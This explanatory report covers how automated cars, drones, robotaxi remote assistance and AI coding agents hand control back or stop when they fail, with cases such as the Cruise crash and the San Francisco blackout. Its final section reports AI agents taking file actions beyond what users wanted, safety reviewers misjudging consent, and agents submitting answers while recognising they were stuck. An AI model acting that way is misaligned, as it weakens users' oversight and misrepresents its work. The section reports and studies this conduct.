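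The car may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power. Otherwise it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request to take over, and the regulation sets no maximum. A driver who falls asleep might go undetected for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warning and the 10 seconds after the request. The car would have driven for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. This is acceptable only because the automation is supposed to be able to drive safely throughout.

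These times come from a version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the supplements up to 2025. The supplements cover topics such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the times.

### The newer UN rules and the British Act

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They come in two versions with the same technical requirements, because countries belong to two different treaties. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that need a person to resume control on request from features that do not. For the first kind, the system must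 check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for a minimal risk condition.

The new rules are less specific than Regulation 157 about how the car reaches this condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they set out when the condition is required but not the process or the final state. The proposed guidance calls for the car to be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and its examples range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) corrects a draft that had allowed driverless features a lower standard. SAE's wording requires both kinds of feature to aim to stop in a safe and legal place after leaving their operational design domain.

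Neither version was binding on manufacturers worldwide in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent out the version for approving new vehicles, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Countries that signed the other treaty, including the United States, are expected to start bringing the rules into national law, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two further rounds of amendments.

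Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows a similar sequence but leaves the number of seconds to later requirements. Under the part *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), a transition demand requires the user to take control by the end of a "transition period". The car must give another alert when the period ends and "deal safely" with a user who has not taken over, as quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

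The Act also makes the user immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself. According to *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this immunity ends with the transition period, except for offences that result from the car failing to respond safely when the user doesn't take over. If the car swerves across two lanes because its fallback is badly designed, a user who slept through the alerts is still immune from prosecution for the swerve. Her immunity does not cover choosing to leave the car where it has stopped illegally.

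Drivers cannot yet rely on this protection, because the government has not brought these sections into force. *Automated vehicles*, published in June 2026, opened a consultation on the safety principles for approving vehicles, which closed on 9 September. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### Where to stop, and whether to

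The rules don't specify the final state because the safest one depends on the vehicle's location and the fault. According to *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from Britain's standards body, BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop immediately.

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
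|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes | Traffic from behind |
| Stop on the shoulder | Brakes, steering, and sensors to the side and rear | The lane changes needed to get there |
| Continue slowly | Nearly everything, at reduced range or speed | The fault gets worse, or faster traffic hits the car |

The danger from behind depends on how quickly the following driver closes the gap. To avoid a collision by braking, that driver needs

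gap = closing speed × reaction time + closing speed² ÷ (2 × braking).

Suppose a following car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and its driver reacts in 2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs a gap of 60 + 75 = 135 m to avoid hitting a stationary car. If the car ahead keeps moving at 15 m/s, the gap needed is only 30 + 19 = 49 m. Over a brow or round a bend, where the following driver sees perhaps 80 m, continuing slowly to the next lay-by could be much safer than stopping. But a car that has lost its forward sensors cannot do this, because it might hit something itself.

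Reaching the shoulder takes more equipment than stopping in lane, so Regulation 157 requires only systems that operate above 60 km/h to be able to do it. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car normally has to wait three seconds before it starts changing lanes. Even if it detects no vehicle approaching in a neighbouring traffic lane, it must assume that one is just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. This precaution is sensible, but it may prevent a car with short-range rear sensors from leaving its lane. China's new standard also gives priority to stopping at the roadside. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes to get there, but may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe.

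### Machines that cannot stop

A car's designers can treat stopping as the last resort, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Its designers therefore duplicate the parts it needs to do this and keep some form of control available throughout the flight. Twin-engine airliners, for example, may cross oceans only on routes that keep them within a set flying time of an airport, calculated with only one engine working. When an autopilot can't continue, it normally hands control to the pilots, as it did on Air France 447.

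Drones have nobody on board to take control if the radio link fails. If a small drone loses its link for more than a few seconds, it typically climbs to a height the operator chose beforehand, flies straight back to its recorded launch point and lands. Some can hover or land on the spot instead. Larger military and government drones usually fly a programmed route to an area where they wait while their operators try to restore the link.

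Each step depends on something that was true before the flight. A drone set to return at a height of 30 m may hit a 40 m crane on the way back if it cannot detect the crane. A drone launched from a boat may return to open water because the boat has moved. Jamming can block satellite navigation along with the radio link, so the drone loses its position when it has to navigate back on its own.

The battery may also run out. A drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air covers 3 km in two minutes with a 10 m/s tailwind. On the way back, the same wind cuts its ground speed to 5 m/s, so the trip takes ten minutes. A drone that turned for home only after using half its battery would not make it back.

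An unmanned aircraft's programmed response to a lost control link sometimes fails to start. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from following its programmed return, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace around Washington, before its operators regained control.

In April 2006 the routine failed for a different reason on a Predator B patrolling the border in Arizona. The NTSB found that the pilot's console had locked up, so he switched control to a second console without first matching its levers to those on the first. One lever was set to cut off fuel, and the engine stopped. The pilot could see that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He then shut down the link on purpose so that the drone would begin its lost-link routine, climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course.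 That routine was suitable for an aircraft that had lost only its link, but without an engine the drone could not climb, and it crashed near Nogales.

### The Cruise crash

A robotaxi in San Francisco made a similar mistake about its own state on 2 October 2023 and seriously injured a pedestrian. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and had nobody at the wheel. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, reconstructs the crash from the outside investigators' reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

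At 9:29 pm a human-driven Nissan in the lane next to the Cruise robotaxi hit a woman who was crossing the road. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath.

About 0.05 seconds later it started moving again. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane. It reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). Cruise's remote staff connected while the car was already moving. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body obstructed the car and made its wheels slip. The software treated the slip as a fault and gradually stopped the car. Part of her legs had been visible to a side camera throughout.

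The Nissan caused the first collision, and its driver fled. The dragging was a separate event that would not have happened if the Cruise car had stayed where it was. Pulling over is a normal and reasonable response to a minor sideswipe, because a stationary car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it. Koopman reports that the investigators published no reason for this design other than reaching a minimal risk condition. Cruise had also been in conflict with the city because its cars obstructed roads and emergency crews, which may have made clearing the lane seem more important.

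The design was unsafe because it relied on the classification being right.

| What has happened | Car stays still | Car pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| Side impact, nobody underneath | Blocks a lane for some minutes | Clears the lane |
| A person is underneath | Does not drag her | Drags her |

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only when the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 0.1%. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her position can't establish that the chance is that low. Koopman would have expected the car to request guidance from its remote staff at this point, but 0.05 seconds was too short for anyone to respond.

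The software also misread the wheel slip, since it did not recognise that a person was causing it. But it slowed down and stopped, which was the right response to the real cause as well. A fallback is more robust if it does little harm when the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

A better classifier would have prevented this dragging, but other misreadings would remain possible. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It told NHTSA that the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should remain stationary. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would drive far enough to find such a case by chance.

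Regulators also acted on how Cruise described the crash. California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it considered that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Incomplete reports can keep others from learning about a faulty fallback, although these findings do not explain why the car moved.

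The existing rules would only partly prevent a repeat of the Cruise accident. Regulation 157 forbids a car to move off by itself after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but allows it to do so after an emergency stop. After a collision it requires a takeover request, which nobody in a driverless car can receive, and whatever response national traffic law demands, which may include standing still. Under the new UN rules, manufacturers will have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that this requirement does not cover a car that reaches one but stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. Cruise's car eventually stopped, so its manoeuvre succeeded by that measure alone, although the injury would presumably have to be reported on other grounds.

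### Degraded modes

A system can sometimes avoid both a handover and a stop by giving up part of its function. Such a degraded mode might limit a car to a lower speed, or keep it from changing lanes after a side sensor fails. For a damaged forward sensor, engineers can calculate the speed limit from the range that is left. If the brakes take effect after 0.5 s and slow the car at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed v satisfies

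0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 4) = remaining range.

With a range of 150 m, the car can travel at 32.7 m/s (118 km/h) and still stop for anything it detects. If the range falls to 50 m, the limit is 18.1 m/s (65 km/h). Regulation 157 similarly requires the system to set its own maximum speed according to the weather and the state of its sensors.

A degraded mode limits the effect of a small fault. A car that can still drive at 65 km/h does not need to wake its driver or stop in a fast lane, and it can often reach an exit. Unlike a separate backup controller, a degraded mode may also keep most of the main software running, including the part that steers around obstacles.

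Bainbridge argued against gradual failure in 1983 because it makes a system harder to monitor. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". If performance falls a little at a time, there is no moment when the supervisor can tell that something has broken. A controller that compensates for a fault, like the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006, makes this worse. A system that stops working at least gets the supervisor's attention while there may still be time to act.

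Engineers can reply that the car can lose speed or range gradually while the display announces the change abruptly. In practice, this means a few fixed steps instead of a continuous decline. For example, the car might run normally with at least 120 m of sensor range, announce a limit of 65 km/h when the range falls below that, and request a takeover below 50 m. The driver then has three states to learn, each with a definite boundary.

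This answers much of Bainbridge's objection, but only for faults that the system can detect. Regulation 157 requires continual self-checks of the sensors' range. It gives the example of confirming, after each start, that the sensors have detected at least one object as far away as the manufacturer declared. This check would expose a sensor that had slowly lost half its range, but it might miss one that still detects lorries at that distance and no longer detects pedestrians.

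A clear announcement may also fail to convey what has been lost. The A330's alternate law is a degraded mode, and the pilot flying on Flight 447 may not have understood that it removed his protection against a stall. The message "stall protection lost" would have made clear what he now had to do himself, whereas "alternate law" names a state of the computers. Each additional degraded mode also adds a set of limits for people to remember, usually for a situation they have rarely or never met.

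The objection is strongest where a person is the main safeguard. A slow decline is particularly dangerous in a Level 2 car because the driver has to notice when the steering gets worse. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, and then she will notice even an obvious failure only if it triggers an alert or a movement she can feel. A driverless car doesn't rely on its occupants to notice a failure, so gradual degradation is easier to defend there, as long as the software or someone monitoring it remotely can tell how much function is left.

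## Asking a remote person for help

When a driverless car's software cannot determine how to continue, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre. This remote assistance may make a fallback manoeuvre unnecessary. The software keeps control, but the car's next move may depend on the person's answer.

### How a request works

Much of the public information about the process comes from letters that seven companies running automated vehicles in the United States wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The letters were published as a set, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Motional's letter, in the same set, gives the example of a robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area. The car stops and sends remote staff a view of the scene and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another,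 such as changing lanes twice to get round a blockage. The software then checks its surroundings again and does not move if it detects something in the path. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send somebody to it.

Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra precaution when they could proceed confidently without help. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most requests before the answer arrives. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle.

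Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio is possible only because agents do not watch the cars. Each agent answers a request from whichever car needs help, then returns to a common pool.

Asking a remote person for help avoids the boredom of supervising a machine that rarely fails, because the remote agent connects to a car only when there is something to decide. But the agent has not been following the scene and has to make sense of it from camera images within seconds. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and an agent who hurries to reduce handling time may make more mistakes.

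### Remote driving and the effect of delay

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the car. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told the senator that its staff can do this. They can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

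Latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote person, matters far more for remote driving than for advice. Suppose someone is driving a car remotely at 30 mph (48 km/h) with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way. If a pedestrian steps out, the car travels 6.7 m before it can receive a command to brake, even if the remote driver reacts instantly.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the delays that the companies gave.

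| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

The report treats this spread as a serious risk and objects to each company setting its own limit. It cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

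The concern is weaker for assistance because the agent takes much longer to answer than the signal takes to travel. If an agent takes 10 seconds to look and answer, moving the work from the Philippines to Michigan would cut the total from 10.5 to 10.3 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 14 m in that time, so the scene may have changed before the answer arrives, even with a perfect connection. The car therefore has to check the scene again before it acts, as all the companies say their cars do.

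### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes each way and no divider, and state law required traffic in both directions to stop. A vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

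An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane beside it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

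The car had stopped correctly, and its uncertainty was reasonable. That uncertainty was its only reason to stay stopped, and the remote person's wrong answer removed it. Without remote assistance, a rule to stay stopped while uncertain would have kept the car in place until the bus left.

A helper's answer is evidence, and the car still has to decide whether it is strong enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives even odds that the signals are active and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

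(0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 2%.

If passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when this probability is below about 0.1%. One "No" from a good agent is therefore not enough. A second, independent "No" would reduce the probability to about 0.04%, but two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake. Waiting also causes little delay, since a school bus seldom stands at a stop for long.

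The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's report raises the possibilities that the agent had no US driving licence or received old images over a slow connection. The licence is an unlikely explanation because this agent was in Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Waymo's agents hold local licences. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, since the typical delay from Waymo's US centres is 150 ms and the car had been standing in front of the bus.

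The drivers of the other five vehicles also broke the law, so the case does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. However, Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives a rough calculation which suggests that Waymo's rate of school bus violations may be about ten times that of human drivers. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, so violations elsewhere may have gone unrecorded.

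Waymo told regulators that it had updated the software in all affected cars to fix the problem by November 2025, two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the known violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. It is not public how many violations followed a wrong answer from an agent and how many were the software's own mistakes. Better training for agents would help only with the former.

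### Whether a car can refuse bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo wrote that its software can reject suggestions, and pointed to a video in which a car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

The Austin case does cast doubt on these assurances, as Markey's office argues, but the cyclist example shows that they hold when a car's own sensors detect something in the way, because the car can then reject the path. The car can't check an agent's answer this way when it asked the question because it couldn't determine the answer itself. In Austin, software that was checking only for collisions may have classified driving past the bus as safe. The danger lay in what the bus's signals meant, and the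 software relied on the agent to interpret them.

Some wrong answers do little harm. If the agent had wrongly answered "Yes" to a question about a bus whose signals were off, the car would have waited unnecessarily. Designers can therefore accept a cautious answer at once and require more evidence for one that sets the car moving. Even a low error rate matters when there are many requests. A fleet that sends 10 requests a minute and gets a wrong answer to one in 1,000 receives about 14 wrong answers a day.

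### What the companies keep secret

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles need help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software's performance, since the cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. It also said that requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility objected that companies count differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This suggests that the software has improved at getting round obstacles, but the total number of interactions could still have risen.

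The senator's report criticizes the companies and is meant to support legislation. A press release from Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced an accompanying bill covering where remote staff may work, their qualifications, permitted delays and reporting. The report presents the missing request rates mainly as evidence that the cars are less autonomous than companies claim. That inference is weak, because a cautious car may send many requests it does not need. The figures are more important for judging staffing, since without the request rate and the time per answer, nobody outside a company can tell whether it has enough helpers for a day with unusually many requests.

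### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. They sometimes also request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the reply.

This worked for the first few hours. According to Waymo's filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm, and replies slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

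The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so the software could usually handle them. But between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others.

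SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

City staff trying to get cars moved also had to wait. The Voice of San Francisco reported that they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one person spent 53 minutes on hold. California has since adopted rules that require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds and allow local emergency officials to order vehicles out of an area electronically, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks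 and Transit*.

Waymo later attributed the stall to a backlog, which fits the evidence better than a lost mobile connection, since nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) had reported that outside experts first suspected the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their helpers. Koopman had told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

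The distinction is not entirely clear, because the software was designed to wait for confirmation. The companies told Markey that their vehicles pull over or stop safely if they lose contact with an agent, but in San Francisco, cars waiting for a slow reply stood at the intersection. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, because it has not reached a proper minimal risk condition without human help.

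### Why the queue grew so long

Waymo has not published the figures needed to reconstruct its backlog, but an invented example shows how one forms. If a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 helpers, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the helpers can give 40 answers a minute. A backlog forms when the cars send requests faster than that.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes. Together the cars make 10 requests a minute, which keeps the 20 helpers busy a quarter of the time. If the requests arrive independently, fewer than one in a million will come when all the helpers are busy. A manager might conclude from these records that the company employs too many helpers.

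Then a blackout makes every car need an answer after an average of 15 minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send about 67 requests a minute, and the helpers can answer only 40. A queue builds up. Since a car that is already waiting sends no new requests, the queue stops growing once the cars still on the move send 40 a minute:

cars driving ÷ 15 = 40, so cars driving = 600.

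The other 400 cars are standing still. They leave the queue at 40 a minute, so the average time from request to answer is

400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes.

For nine and a half of those minutes, nobody is looking at the car's request for help. The queue also forms quickly, with about 250 cars stationary 15 minutes after the blackout begins to have this effect and about 350 after half an hour.

More helpers would shorten the wait, but the company would need about twice as many to avoid it:

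| Helpers during the blackout | Cars stopped | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 25 | 250 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 40 | About 30 | About 30 seconds |

On ordinary days, those 40 helpers would be busy only an eighth of the time.

Staffing for average demand works when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a fallen branch, because these events average out across a large fleet. A company that expects 10 requests per minute will rarely get 20 in a minute and almost never 40. Demand looks steadier as the fleet grows, so the company can reasonably employ fewer helpers per car. This reasoning fails when many cars need help for the same reason. In a blackout, dark traffic signals affect every car in the area, and a larger fleet sends more requests at once. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it plans staffing from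 request rates by city and time of day and from expected trips and mileage. This data reflects the evening rush but includes few blackouts.

The example also leaves out things that would make the delay worse. If crowded intersections were harder to judge and each answer took 45 seconds instead of 30, 600 cars would be stopped and the average response would take 22.5 minutes. Smith points out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The second car in a line can't move until someone clears the first, so answering requests in order of arrival wastes effort. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create delays that keep growing, beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

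### Fewer requests instead of more helpers

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there have less need to confirm that a signal is out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, if the change reduced requests to one per hour of driving, the original 20 helpers would be busy about 40% of the time and almost no car would have to wait.

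The drawback is that nobody checks the software's judgement at those intersections. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. The 7,000 crossings are reasonable evidence that the cars can do without most of the confirmations, but they do not show how many mistakes the agents prevented.

A company can also withdraw cars before they get stuck. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. If the company in the example parked 400 cars at the start of the blackout, the remaining 600 would send about 39 requests a minute, just within the helpers' capacity. As many cars would be moving as if none had been parked, but the other 400 would be at the kerb instead of in intersections.

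This works only if the company acts early. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, and by then the queue in the example would have nearly reached its full length. Waymo told the supervisors that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals.

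The alert and the regional marking both concern traffic signals. An earthquake could also leave rubble in the road, close bridges and cut the mobile network. Cars would then request help with problems that a blackout marker does not cover, or be unable to send requests at all. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that address lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and overwhelmed retrieval crews together, because one disaster can cause all three.

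## Software agents: unclear conditions and requests for approval

An AI agent that writes software or operates a computer can also stop and ask a person for help. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, runs the commands it proposes and returns the results. The agent may take hundreds of steps before a person does anything. Control, or part of it, then passes to the person in one of four ways:

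- Approval: the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, and waits for the user to allow or refuse it.
- Clarification: the agent asks a question, for example which of two folders the user meant.
- Interruption: the user stops the agent midway to correct it or take over.
- Return of work: the agent stops and gives back what it has done, finished or not.

If an agent guesses which folder to delete and reports only that the job is done, the failure is silent because nothing prompts the user to check.

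### How often agents stop and users step in

The AI company Anthropic has published the most detailed usage figures, mainly for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

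At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could approve all actions in advance. More experienced users did this more often, and they also interrupted Claude Code more often.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with everything approved in advance | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

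Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This conclusion is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures do not show how many mistakes these users missed. If Anthropic is right, they have moved to a kind of supervision that tends to make people complacent.

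Anthropic also had Claude, its family of models, classify the reasons for 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), which suggests that the agent often lacked information it had not asked for.

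On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is some evidence that it notices when it is unsure, but the counts don't show how often it should have asked.

### Approving by habit

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of proposed actions if 97% were harmless.

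An experiment in the August article provides more direct evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Paid testers may also lose interest faster. Still, real users would have to be far more attentive than the testers for approval prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

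Anthropic used the result to support auto mode, in which a second AI system, rather than the user, reviews actions. On 14 August the company began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that auto mode would have missed the other 11%. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing system detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

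Approval prompts can also be hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The paper gives the example of a prompt that asks to run a script without showing what the script will do.

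### Whether agents notice that a task is unclear

Researchers test whether agents ask questions when they should by removing information from their tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps. A database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing information only if a question concerns one of the gaps.

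The researchers measured recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that concerned a gap. They combined these into one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The table also shows how often each model solved a task at least once in three attempts.

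| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |

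The agents noticed gaps more often than the fall in solved tasks suggests, because they had to resolve every gap to pass. In database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of catching each of four gaps, it would catch all four in 14% of attempts.

Many gaps became visible only after the work began. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the database tasks without access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent asked to raise all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of them.

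According to Scale AI, the company that built the benchmark, in 45% of one class of failures Claude explicitly recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models probably do better. In the ranking by Scale Labs, the company's research arm, Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra is third with 65.32. If these are Ask-F1 scores, both exceed the best result in the April paper.

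Other recent tests still find large weaknesses. *NFTBench* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks involving NFTs, a type of digital token. Ten of them solved at most 30% of the ten artificial tasks that required clarification. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each solved 194 of the 213 tasks overall, but Opus solved 11 of the 13 that required clarification and DeepSeek only six. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the results show that an overall score can hide this weakness.

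The kind of missing information also matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, making the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or absent. With full information, the agents completed the task and obeyed its constraints in 76.5% of runs.

| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
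| Context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were left out, agents completed the work in 77.5% of runs, but in none of them did they obey all the constraints. This is partly because they were scored on rules that nobody had told them. Some could have asked, but users take a considerable risk if they assume an agent will ask about unstated limits. The results for unclear goals may also understate the agents' abilities, because nobody answered their questions and a run that stopped to wait usually counted as a failure.

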